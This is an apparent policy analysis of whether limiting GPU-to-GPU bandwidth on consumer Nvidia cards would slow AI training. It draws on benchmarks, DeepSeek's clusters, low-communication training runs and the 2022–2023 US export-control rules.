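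The worst reported slowdown is also the least well documented. In *How to enable P2P access?*, a forum user with eight RTX 3090s in one server, without NVLink, wrote that training on all eight was almost as slow as on one. He was using a driver from 2021 and blamed the communication between the cards. A slowdown that large would require the cards to spend about seven times as long exchanging data as computing. In the one-billion-parameter example, the bandwidth would have to be about 0.2 GB/s, far below what a working PCIe slot carries. The user may have been training a small model with frequent exchanges, or the server may have been badly configured.

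The most informative recent test dates from 2026. According to the summary by NeuronFeed, an AI news site, the tester put two RTX 3090s into a machine with a server processor and full-width PCIe 4.0 slots and trained with FSDP, PyTorch's version of the ZeRO-3 sharding scheme. Training was three times as fast over NVLink as through main memory. With P2P enabled by the patched driver, training reached more than 90 per cent of its NVLink speed.

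The formula matches both results only if data moved through main memory at about 4 GB/s or less on that machine, assuming that bandwidth caused all of the waiting. That is close to the estimate for the RTX 2080s and to the 1.9 GB/s on the machine with the RTX 5090s. The tester had a server processor and full-width slots, so the software probably limited the rate as much as the hardware did. Rates of 2 to 4 GB/s may be common for people who use the standard software without tuning it.

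The same tester then reduced the number of PCIe lanes, as a stricter hardware cap would. FSDP training slowed considerably with eight lanes per card and became almost unusable with four. NVLink kept its full speed because its data bypassed the PCIe slots.

Luo and colleagues published all-reduce speeds for the RTX 5090 with and without P2P, but no matching pair of training runs. The estimate that a job like theirs would slow by less than 2 per cent is therefore a calculation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

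### Tests with trained models

Most recent tests of consumer cards measure how fast the cards run a trained model rather than how fast they train one. These tests usually use tensor parallelism, so they at least show how well that method works over slow links.

*Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports a test of a 27-billion-parameter model running across two cards. The cards' owner switched P2P on and off with a single setting and confirmed in the logs that this changed the data's route. He tested prompts of three lengths with one, four and eight requests at a time. With P2P the cards produced 2.7 per cent more text on average, and the nine results ranged from a loss of 1.9 per cent to a gain of 4.7 per cent.

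He ran each combination only once, so differences of a few per cent could be noise. In an earlier test on the same machine, he repeated a long coding task several times and found that P2P made the cards 5 to 7 per cent slower. The two tests used different settings, so neither result disproves the other. He also warned that public reports of gains between 10 and 30 per cent, such as one for two RTX 3090s, came from people who had changed other things too. The RTX 3090 report combined the driver patch with tuning for mixture-of-experts models, so its gain can't be attributed to P2P alone.

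The owner of two mid-range RTX 5060 Ti cards ran a more careful test in June 2026. *Budget Dual RTX 5060 Ti* compares the same two settings on another model with 27 billion parameters, alternating between them for three runs each. P2P increased output by 8 to 14 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests. With a single request, output varied between runs by almost as much as the gain, but P2P was faster at every load.

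The two cards shared a very slow connection of about 3.5 GB/s, and P2P didn't make it faster. But P2P reduced the delay per message from 18 microseconds to 0.4, and the owner attributed the gain to this.

A rough calculation supports him. A model of that size typically has about 60 layers, and running it with tensor parallelism takes two all-reduces per layer, or about 120 per pass. At 18 microseconds each, the delays add up to about 2.2 milliseconds. With one request at a time, the gap between bursts of output was 2.1 milliseconds longer without P2P. The runs varied enough that the close match may be partly luck.

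Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, reached a similar conclusion using four RTX A5000 workstation cards joined in NVLink pairs. Splitting an eight-billion-parameter model across all four cards produced only about 1.5 times the output of one card. They traced about 80 per cent of the shortfall in time per token to coordinating the cards. When they moved a pair of cards from NVLink to PCIe, data travelled at nearly the same rate, because the messages were small and starting and synchronising each exchange took most of the time.

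With a model of 70 billion parameters, two separate pairs of cards beat a single group of four in every test. The single group made about 200 times as many explicit all-reduce calls, and the pairs kept most of their advantage when moved from NVLink to PCIe. The number of cards in a group therefore mattered more than link speed. However, the prompts were only about a dozen tokens long, so the tests left out the stage where bandwidth matters most.

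In the test of two RTX 3090s that NeuronFeed summarised, NVLink sped up the processing of long prompts by 30 per cent compared with sending data through main memory, but made no difference to generating text. The cards exchange messages of many megabytes for a long prompt, but only a few kilobytes for each generated token. With P2P enabled, the cards processed prompts at almost the same speed as with NVLink. Tensor parallelism with P2P lost about 5 per cent of its speed with eight PCIe lanes instead of 16, and about 15 per cent with four.

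Nvidia's *How to Build a Multi-GPU AI PC* gives similar advice. It recommends at least eight lanes of PCIe 5.0 per card and says that the cards pass large activations through main memory. Nvidia evidently considers this host staging acceptable for customers with two cards.

### What memory and computing speed cost

Consumer and data-centre cards differ in more than their links, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the links. Luo and colleagues compared the RTX 5090 with the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

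| | RTX 5090 | H200 | H200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 209.5 trillion | 989.5 trillion | 4.7 times |
| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB | 4.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 2.7 times |
| Link between cards, both directions | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 7 times |

The first row shows another restriction, unrelated to the links. The RTX 5090 can do 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but only if it keeps its running totals in 16 bits. Training usually keeps them in 32 bits for accuracy, and according to Luo and colleagues, Nvidia artificially limits the card to half its speed in that case. By this measure, matching the nominal speed of an H100 takes about 4.7 RTX 5090s, rather than the 2.4 that the higher rating suggests. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 47,000 cards for nominal speed alone. Grunewald's ratio of three to one for real training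 may therefore be too favourable to the RTX 5090.

The simplest way to isolate the slowdown caused by the links is to time the same job on one card and then on several. One card exchanges nothing, so any difference between it and a single data-centre card comes from computing speed and memory. If eight cards run the job six times as fast as one, a quarter of their potential speed is lost to exchanging data and coordination. Lambda found that two cards trained BERT 1.7 times as fast as one, a loss of about 15 per cent.

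The effects of memory and links also can't be separated cleanly, because a model that doesn't fit on one card has to be divided, which creates traffic that a larger card would avoid. Tsinghua's model is a mild example. Its parameters take up only 4 GB, but Luo and colleagues still had to pack the optimiser's records carefully to fit within 32 GB. In the first phase, they split the model across two cards, with 18 layers on one and only 10 on the other because the second card also had to do the heavy work of turning the model's output into word probabilities.

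Memory bandwidth also limited the cards. With 8-bit arithmetic, they finished their calculations so quickly that they often waited for data from their own memory. Larger batches on each card would have used the processor better but would also have filled the memory. The fastest setting that fitted in memory was two sequences at a time.

The cards still reached about 73 per cent of their theoretical speed, weighted for the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The other 27 per cent includes time lost to waiting for memory, uneven loads and all communication within and between the three servers. Once the researchers had removed Nvidia's software restrictions, perfect links could therefore have made training at most 37 per cent faster (1/0.73 ≈ 1.37).

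### How slow the links would have to be

Luo and colleagues estimated that an RTX 5090 gives about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200. This is probably too high, since they compared their own costs, spread over five years, with the price of renting an H200. A cap would have to slow training about 2.7-fold to cancel this advantage, which is less than the fourfold target. Removing NVLink and P2P slows data-parallel training on a well-built server by only a few per cent, far short of either figure.

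The formula also gives the bandwidth at which training slows by a given factor. In the example with two cards and one batch per update, cutting bandwidth to about 0.47 GB/s makes training take 2.7 times as long as over NVLink, and cutting it to about 0.27 GB/s makes training take four times as long. With four batches per update, the fourfold slowdown requires cutting bandwidth to 0.07 GB/s. Faster cards would raise these limits, and larger batches would lower them.

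The cap would have to be below about 1 GB/s, the speed of a single PCIe 3.0 lane, which is the narrowest connection on an old motherboard. Even 10 Gb/s Ethernet is faster than one such lane, so the cards could exchange their gradients over the network instead. The cap would also have to cover transfers between cards that pass through the host's memory, which a card can't easily distinguish from a game loading textures.

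## Testing the cap against training across many machines

Training on a large cluster depends on the network between machines, however fast the links inside each machine are. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 30,000 consumer cards in 3,750 machines, and the cards would have to combine their results across all of them. Limiting communication inside each machine slows training only to the extent that cards are waiting for data from other cards in the same machine rather than from the network.

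### From a card in one machine to a card in another

Nvidia's GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets network adapters move gradients directly between the memory of data-centre cards in different machines.

Nvidia doesn't support it on GeForce cards. Nvidia's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* lists Tesla and Quadro cards, the traditional names of its data-centre and professional lines. In *Rivermax & GPUDirect*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user with a GeForce card asked for help and learned that the whole family lacks support. Ginsengelf, in *GPUDirect RDMA with Geforce GTX 10xx?*, got the same answer about an older generation. A GeForce card therefore has to use main memory at both ends:

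1. Card A copies the block into its machine's main memory.
2. The network adapter reads the block from there and sends it.
3. The adapter in the other machine writes the block into main memory.
4. Card B copies the block into its own memory.

The two extra copies add relatively little time on a slow network. A 50 MB block takes 40 milliseconds over 10 Gb/s Ethernet, and each copy over PCIe 4.0 adds about 2 milliseconds. Over a 200 Gb/s network the block crosses in 2 milliseconds, so the copies could nearly triple the time unless the software copies and sends data at the same time. A company with a fast network might try to restore the direct route, as Hotz restored P2P. Nvidia says the direct route uses standard PCI Express features, which suggests that a modified driver could restore it.

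### When the network is the slower part

Many machines with eight cards each can sum their gradients in three stages. First, the cards in each machine add up their gradients, so that each card holds a different eighth of that machine's total. Each card then adds its eighth to the matching eighths from the other machines. Finally, the cards in each machine share the results, so that every card has the full sum.

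If the gradients have size S, each card sends 1.75 × S inside its machine, as in an ordinary eight-card ring. With n machines, each machine sends 2(n − 1)/n × S over the network, which is S for two machines and almost 2 × S for hundreds.

The table applies this to training a one-billion-parameter model, whose gradients take up 2 GB, on a large cluster. For the stages inside each machine, it uses the speeds Luo and colleagues measured on eight RTX 5090s, which were 27.34 GB/s with P2P and 14.75 GB/s without it.

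| Network speed | Time on the network | Whole exchange with P2P | Whole exchange without P2P | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 3.20 s | 3.33 s | 3.44 s | 3% |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.32 s | 0.45 s | 0.56 s | 24% |
| 200 Gb/s | 0.16 s | 0.29 s | 0.40 s | 38% |
| 800 Gb/s | 0.04 s | 0.17 s | 0.28 s | 65% |

Without P2P, the network is the bottleneck below about 135 Gb/s. With P2P, that threshold rises to about 250 Gb/s. A ban on P2P therefore reduces performance most for owners who have spent the most on networking.

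Even there the ban slows training only slightly, because each step also includes computing time. In the earlier example, each card computed for about 2.45 seconds per step. With that time included, the ban makes a step 2 per cent longer on the slowest network and 4 per cent longer on the fastest. The slowdown would be greater for cards that compute faster or process less text per step.

### DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s

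The best evidence from a large cluster with weak links comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes its cluster of about 10,000 A100s, which the company designed in 2021 around the version of the card that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot. Each machine held eight cards and one 200 Gb/s network adapter, and at first had no NVLink. Nvidia's own A100 server, the DGX, has nine such adapters and joins all eight cards with NVLink.

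Nvidia's NCCL library summed gradients across these machines at only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. A100s support direct network access, but the AMD processors in the machines forwarded data between card and adapter at no more than about 9 GB/s. DeepSeek wrote its own library, HFReduce, which has the processor do the adding:

1. Each card copies its gradients into main memory.
2. The processor adds up the eight sets.
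3. The machines sum their totals over the network, from main memory to main memory.
4. Each card copies the result back.

In a ring, each piece of data crosses a card's slot almost twice in each direction. HFReduce needs one crossing each way and leaves the cards free to keep computing. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s in tests on 16 to 1,440 cards. At those speeds, combining the 2 GB of gradients in the example would take about 0.25 to 0.32 seconds.

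DeepSeek trained an image model in half the time PyTorch's standard method needed, and kept 88 per cent of ideal scaling from 32 to 512 cards. For LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, a training step took 64.1 seconds on 64 cards and 9.7 seconds on 512. An and colleagues report 91 per cent efficiency, but those two times give 82 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters kept 93 per cent of ideal scaling on 320 cards and 76 per cent on 640, relative to its speed on 40 cards.

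They estimate that the cluster delivered 80 per cent of the performance of a DGX cluster at about half the cost. Much of the shortfall comes from the cards themselves, because the slot version of the A100 does matrix arithmetic at 83 per cent of the speed of the version in the DGX. The weaker links saved a lot of money on the network, which they estimate would have cost more than ten times as much for a DGX cluster of that size.

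HFReduce, the main method, can run on consumer cards without P2P or direct network access because it moves gradients through PCIe slots, main memory and the network. DeepSeek sped up some copies with GDRCopy, a tool that relies on GPUDirect RDMA. Without GDRCopy, traffic through main memory would rise from 24 to 30 times the size of the gradients. That would lower the theoretical limit from 13.3 GB/s to 10.7 GB/s, which is still above the speed DeepSeek reached.

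DeepSeek's results for language models carry over less well to consumer cards. When the company began training large language models, it added NVLink bridges between pairs of A100s to use tensor parallelism. An and colleagues don't report comparable training times without the bridges, and neither the RTX 4090 nor the RTX 5090 supports them. Each A100 also had 40 GB of memory, more than any GeForce card so far. For its next cluster, DeepSeek planned one network adapter per card because mixture-of-experts models exchange so much data. It later trained its V3 model on H800s, data-centre cards whose links Nvidia had slowed to meet US export rules.

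Fire-Flyer shows that good software can make up for missing links between graphics cards when models are small or split into pipelines. It also took several dozen developers, which large companies can afford but most university laboratories cannot.

### Training separately and synchronising rarely

DeepSeek still exchanged gradients at every update. In low-communication training, groups of cards exchange them hundreds of times less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later work builds on. It calls each group a worker, which can be one card, one machine or a whole cluster.

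1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records how far its training moved the model.
4. The workers average these differences, which is the only communication between them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared starting copy, and the next round begins.

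Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps worker A has moved it to 0.90 and worker B to 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so it may move the parameter somewhat further.

Sending 2 GB over a 10 Gb/s link takes 1.6 seconds. If two workers synchronise only every 100 steps, this adds an average of 0.016 seconds to each step, compared with 2.45 seconds of computing. Synchronising every 500 steps adds 0.003 seconds. With many workers, each sends nearly 4 GB, which nearly doubles the added time but still leaves it a small fraction of the computing time.

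Synchronising less often also weakens a cap inside a single machine, because each card can be its own worker. With one exchange per step, a cap had to hold bandwidth to about 0.27 GB/s to make training on two cards take four times as long. With an exchange every 100 steps, it would have to hold bandwidth to about 2.7 MB/s, or 21 Mb/s, for the same slowdown. That would make a graphics card's slot slower than a typical home internet upload, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts at around 60 Mb/s.

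Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight workers synchronising every 500 steps, a model with 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism with the same computing and training time. Synchronising every 1,000 steps made perplexity only 2.9 per cent worse than synchronising every 50. The models were tiny, and in all but one test the workers started from a partly trained model, so the results needed confirming at a larger scale.

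### Runs across many machines up to late 2026

Several companies have since trained larger models over the internet. Some of their reports give efficiency as the share of time that cards spend computing instead of waiting, and others give it as the share of the cards' nominal arithmetic speed that went into training. The second figure is always much lower, even in the best data centres.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
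|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Data-centre: up to 112 H100s | 83–96% of time computing |
| Node0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion tokens | Consumer: over 1,700 cards | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Data-centre: 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 94.5% of time computing |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | about 500 billion tokens | Mixed | 20.5% of nominal speed |
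| Puro-2B (2026) | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | Consumer: 24 RTX 5090s in three servers | 73% of theoretical speed |

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, trained INTELLECT-1 on machines in three continents using DiLoCo with 8-bit gradients. The cards used 36 to 41 per cent of their nominal speed, close to the 38 to 43 per cent that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in ordinary clusters. The model was weak. It scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 41.7 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text.

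*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) narrowed that gap. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6 per cent, after training on about half as much text. It did worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works at this size, but not that it produces a model on par with current ones.

Each group trained for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, and then exchanged its differences in compressed form. It sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced the data from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146 times less. Each group added the values it had left out to the next round, so small changes were eventually sent.

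The stated network speeds are hard to reconcile with the stated times. At 146 times compression, a model with 72 billion parameters produces about 2 GB per group and round. Each group downloads the contributions of all the others, about 16 on average, which would take more than eight minutes at the 500 Mb/s that Lidin and colleagues assume. They report 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The times would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, eight times as fast, but the run would then have needed connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres and rare in homes.

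Both runs used data-centre cards joined by fast links inside each machine, so they are weaker evidence about consumer cards than their headlines suggest. They do show that large models can now be trained over slow links between machines.

**Pluralis's runs.** Pluralis designs its system for consumer cards and splits the model into a pipeline so that no card has to hold all of it. Its *What is Agora?* lists Node0, which trained on 37 billion tokens, about five per parameter, so it was mainly a test of the system. Pluralis-8B went much further. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors joined and left over 40 days, most of them using consumer cards on internet connections.

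Counting contributors overstates how much the consumer cards did. In May 2026 Pluralis' *Agora* dashboard showed that Pluralis was running 92 per cent of the computing power. The 61 machines then connected averaged about 466 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is more than a single RTX 5090 can do, so if each machine had one card, some must have been data-centre cards. Together they were equivalent to about 29 H100s. The cards ran at 20.5 per cent of their nominal speed, about half the 40 per cent that the dashboard lists for eight H100s in one machine. Pluralis-13B followed in September 2026, trained on 62 billion tokens, but Pluralis calls it a systems test.

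The clearest success on consumer cards is still Tsinghua University's Puro-2B, which was trained in one place. *Puro 2B Base*, its model card, puts the cost at $6,891 at rental prices. The model's results approached those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model Alibaba released in 2024.

Even the larger of these consumer-card runs, Pluralis-8B, is small. It took roughly 2.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Epoch AI describes GPT-4 and its contemporaries as similar in scale to a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 800 times as many. Nobody seems to have reported training a GPT-4-level model on consumer cards.

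Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, suit scattered cards better than training from scratch does. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scored results. Each card can generate attempts by itself, and Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that this step often takes more than 90 per cent of the time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters this way across a global network that anyone could join. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in that run and says the ones generating attempts supplied four times as much computing as the ones updating the model.

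Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, is another such case. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that compression increased throughput more than 40-fold over slow internet links, with results that matched or exceeded those of uncompressed training. A cap would therefore do very little to stop people from building on published models.

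### Memory, unreliable machines and losses at scale

Consumer cards have too little memory to train large models with the simplest form of DiLoCo, in which each worker holds the whole model. Fortune (2025) reported that Pluralis chose a different approach because of this limit. Training takes about four to ten times as much memory as storing the model at two bytes per parameter, so one RTX 5090 could train a model with 1.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a machine with eight could train one with 13 to 32 billion. Each Covenant-72B worker would need three to six of these eight-card machines.

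Developers can get around this limit with pipelines, but these have to send activations for every batch. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, considers a model with 7.5 billion parameters split into 32 stages. Sending the activations for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens takes about 5 seconds per stage at 100 Mb/s, or almost three minutes for one pass through the model. Pluralis redesigned the model to shrink its activations to a hundredth of their size, which cuts each transfer to 0.05 seconds.

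*ResBM* (2026) argues that compressing activations is fundamentally harder than compressing gradients, because activation errors compound from layer to layer, while the errors of the copies in data parallelism are independent. It treats Pluralis's 100-fold figure as a claim but calls the method the most significant advance so far. It is not yet known whether such compression still works for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

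Unreliable machines caused Pluralis more trouble. During the Node0 run, volunteers disconnected so often that some machines could average their gradients with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let the machines' copies of the weights drift apart and corrected them with occasional partial averaging. A company with 30,000 cards in its own building would avoid most of these problems and could buy a much faster network than any volunteer has. The volunteer runs are therefore best treated as a worst case for the developer when judging a cap.

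The loss of quality with more workers is harder to avoid. Douillard and colleagues found that going from 8 to 64 workers, with eight times as much computing, improved perplexity by less than 1 per cent. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one worker to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in workers adds another factor of 1.5, training with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as ordinary training.

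The same rule gives a rough estimate for the 30,000-card cluster:

| Arrangement of 30,000 cards | Workers | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 100 machines on a fast network | about 38 | 2 times |
| Each machine is a worker | 3,750 | 5 times |
| Each card is a worker | 30,000 | 7.5 times |

Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near these numbers, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Under the rule, the developer has a strong reason to buy a network fast enough for all the machines to exchange gradients at every step, because that avoids the loss altogether. The rule also gives an upper estimate of the effect of a cap inside the machine. If the cap forced every card to train alone, there would be 30,000 workers instead of 3,750, and training would cost 1.5 times as much.

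Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to happen at that scale this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest models. Their computing had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so the gap would close in five or six years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough cards for that. This doubt doesn't apply to a company that already has the cards in one place.

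### Which aims a cap inside the machine still serves

The cap still slows developers who spread one model across the cards of a machine and exchange data at every step. Lidin and colleagues did this inside each group of eight B200s, using a sharding scheme like ZeRO-3. With 72 billion parameters, each card sends about 380 GB per step. That takes 0.4 seconds over the B200's NVLink and would take 26 seconds at the 14.75 GB/s that eight RTX 5090s reached without P2P. The exchange between groups over the internet took 70 seconds every 30 steps, which averages 2.3 seconds per step. With slow links inside each machine, communication within a group could have taken far longer than communication between groups.

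A developer facing this slowdown would switch to a pipeline. With the amount of text that each group processed per step, about 6.4 GB would cross each boundary between cards in each direction, which would take 0.4 seconds at the same speed. Pipelines have idle time and are harder to balance, so the developer would lose some efficiency and need more engineering time, but the loss would be far smaller than a fourfold slowdown.

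A competent team can work around a cap inside the machine for mid-sized training with some extra engineering. The cap also does little against serving and reinforcement learning, where most of the work needs no fast links. It would hinder frontier training most, because tensor parallelism and very large mixture-of-experts models are common there and every workaround adds to the losses already present in a consumer cluster. Even there, the number of cards and the cost of the network would be much bigger obstacles.

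### What a limit on network traffic would involve

A manufacturer could try to limit network traffic from the card's side, but the card can't tell which copies in main memory will go on to the network, so the cap would have to cover everything that leaves through the slot. To make training take four times as long when cards synchronise every 100 steps, the cap would have to be about 2.7 MB/s. If it applied in both directions, a game that loads 10 GB of textures would take about an hour to start. A cap on outgoing data alone wouldn't slow texture loading, but it would still interfere with recording video, editing and scientific work. The developer could also respond by synchronising every 500 steps.

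A government could instead restrict network adapters and switches. Adapters of 200 Gb/s and above go mostly to data centres, so restricting them would affect few households. It would slow ordinary data parallelism and push developers towards low-communication methods, with the loss in quality that Epoch AI estimates. But it would also affect banks, cloud companies and laboratories not involved in AI training. Equipment of 10 Gb/s is too common to control.

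Inspecting the traffic looks even less promising. Lidin and colleagues had their groups exchange data through an ordinary cloud storage service, with each group uploading a file of about 2 GB roughly every 21 minutes. From outside, these uploads could look like backups.

The cluster itself remains visible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres are attractive to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners, and that low-communication methods weaken this advantage. A hall with 30,000 consumer cards, each drawing around 450 watts, still uses more than 13 megawatts. An inspector could find it more easily from its electricity supply than from its network traffic, unless the owner divided the cards among many smaller sites and accepted the losses that come with more workers.

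## Writing a bandwidth limit into law: the US threshold of 2022 and its removal in 2023

For about a year from October 2022, the United States required a licence to export a data-centre chip to China only if the chip was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips to get below the threshold, and the government then dropped the link-speed condition. A law limiting multi-GPU scaling on consumer cards would face the same problems of defining link speed, measuring it, and dealing with chips redesigned to avoid the limit.

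### Two conditions that had to be met together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip bound for China if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its links to other chips could carry 600 GB/s or more in total, counting both directions.
2. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more.

The link total covered every input and output except connections to memory chips, so the PCIe slot counted as well as NVLink. The rule also applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a rate that met the threshold, so a limit that customers could remove by reprogramming the chip would not have exempted it. Exporters had to use the highest rate the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

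Both numbers closely match the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre card at the time. Its NVLink carries 600 GB/s and its TPP is 4,992.

Weaker chips had to meet only one of the bureau's two thresholds to be covered. A chip fell into this lower class if it could do 8 trillion operations per second or its links carried 150 GB/s. Every recent gaming card meets the speed threshold, but exporting chips in this class requires a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

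The export list also contained older limits on combining processors. One entry covers assemblies designed to join 16 or more processors. Another covers equipment that connects computers at more than 80 MB/s, a threshold below the 125 MB/s of ordinary office Ethernet. But a note to that entry exempts internal buses and network controllers, so the entry leaves out most of the equipment used to build a cluster.

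### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia slowed the links between its chips but kept their speed at AI arithmetic. It cut NVLink from 600 GB/s on the A100 to 400 GB/s on the A800, and from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 400 GB/s on the H800. Including PCIe, the A800 reaches 464 GB/s and the H800 reaches 528 GB/s, both below the 600 GB/s limit. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold.

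The all-reduce formula gives a rough estimate of how much the bandwidth limit slows a buyer's training. Suppose eight cards train a model with one billion parameters, each card sustains 400 trillion operations per second, and computing stops while the cards exchange data.

| Method | Step on H100s | Step on H800s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 0.25 s | 0.26 s | 4% |
| Tensor parallelism | 0.41 s | 0.62 s | 50% |

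Tensor parallelism on a small model is close to the worst case for a slower link, and even there the slowdown is much smaller than the fourfold one that a cap on consumer cards would need to cause.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how a skilled team trained a large model on the slower cards. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in under two months. The company estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per card-hour and excluding earlier research. The run took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

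To move tokens to the cards that held their experts, DeepSeek counted on 160 GB/s for the H800's NVLink and 50 GB/s for each card's network connection, so NVLink was only 3.2 times as fast as the network. It planned the traffic around that ratio:

1. The model chooses eight experts for each token, spread over at most four machines.
2. The token crosses the network once for each of those machines.
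3. The card that receives it passes it over NVLink to the cards that hold the chosen experts.

In the time one token takes to cross the network, NVLink can deliver it to about three experts. A token sent to four machines can therefore reach about 13 experts before NVLink becomes the bottleneck, and V3 uses only eight.

DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for handling traffic, and programmed them at a lower level than Nvidia's usual tools allow. Its pipeline runs in both directions at once, so cards can compute for one direction while data for the other is in transit. Much of this would also help on H100s, so the 15 per cent of blocks reserved for traffic does not measure the computing capacity lost to the slower link.

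A follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), connects the hardware more directly to the export rule. DeepSeek gave each machine eight 400 Gb/s network adapters, partly to make up for NVLink being slower under the 2022 rule's limit on the chip's links.

V3 is weaker evidence about consumer cards. The H800's NVLink nominally carries 200 GB/s in each direction, almost 14 times what Luo and colleagues measured per card when eight RTX 5090s exchanged data through main memory. DeepSeek showed that good engineers can cope with links half as fast as an H100's, but a consumer card without P2P has links about 30 times slower than an H100's.

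### Why the bureau dropped the link condition

The US government replaced the rule in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which officials updated for the new rules, attributes the removal of the interconnect bandwidth threshold to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security.

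The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained the decision more fully in section C of the new rule. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The A800 and H800 fit that description. DeepSeek published V3 more than a year later, so its success played no part in the decision.

When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, the bureau replied in the rule that it was keeping this parameter in the revised entry. But the new conditions contain only TPP and a measure called performance density, so the reply was probably left over from an earlier draft.

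Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop buyers from replacing one large restricted chip with several smaller data-centre chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the old performance line, but its density would still be about 19.

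The new rule has two classes:

| Class | A data-centre chip falls into it if |
|---|---|
| Most powerful | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| Less powerful | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A manufacturer could still avoid the 2023 rule by dividing the H100's design into ten chips with a TPP of about 1,580 each, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips. The bureau dropped the link condition, but its replacement still relies on very small chips being awkward to combine.

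Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just under the new limits. It is as large as the H100, but Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, leaving a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. It therefore computes much more slowly than the H800. Nvidia also restored NVLink to 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's speed, since the rule no longer limited it.

### How the 2023 rule treats gaming cards

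Gaming chips have high performance densities too. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,280 on 609 square millimetres, or 8.7 per square millimetre. The density criterion alone would have blocked many gaming cards, so the bureau treated them separately.

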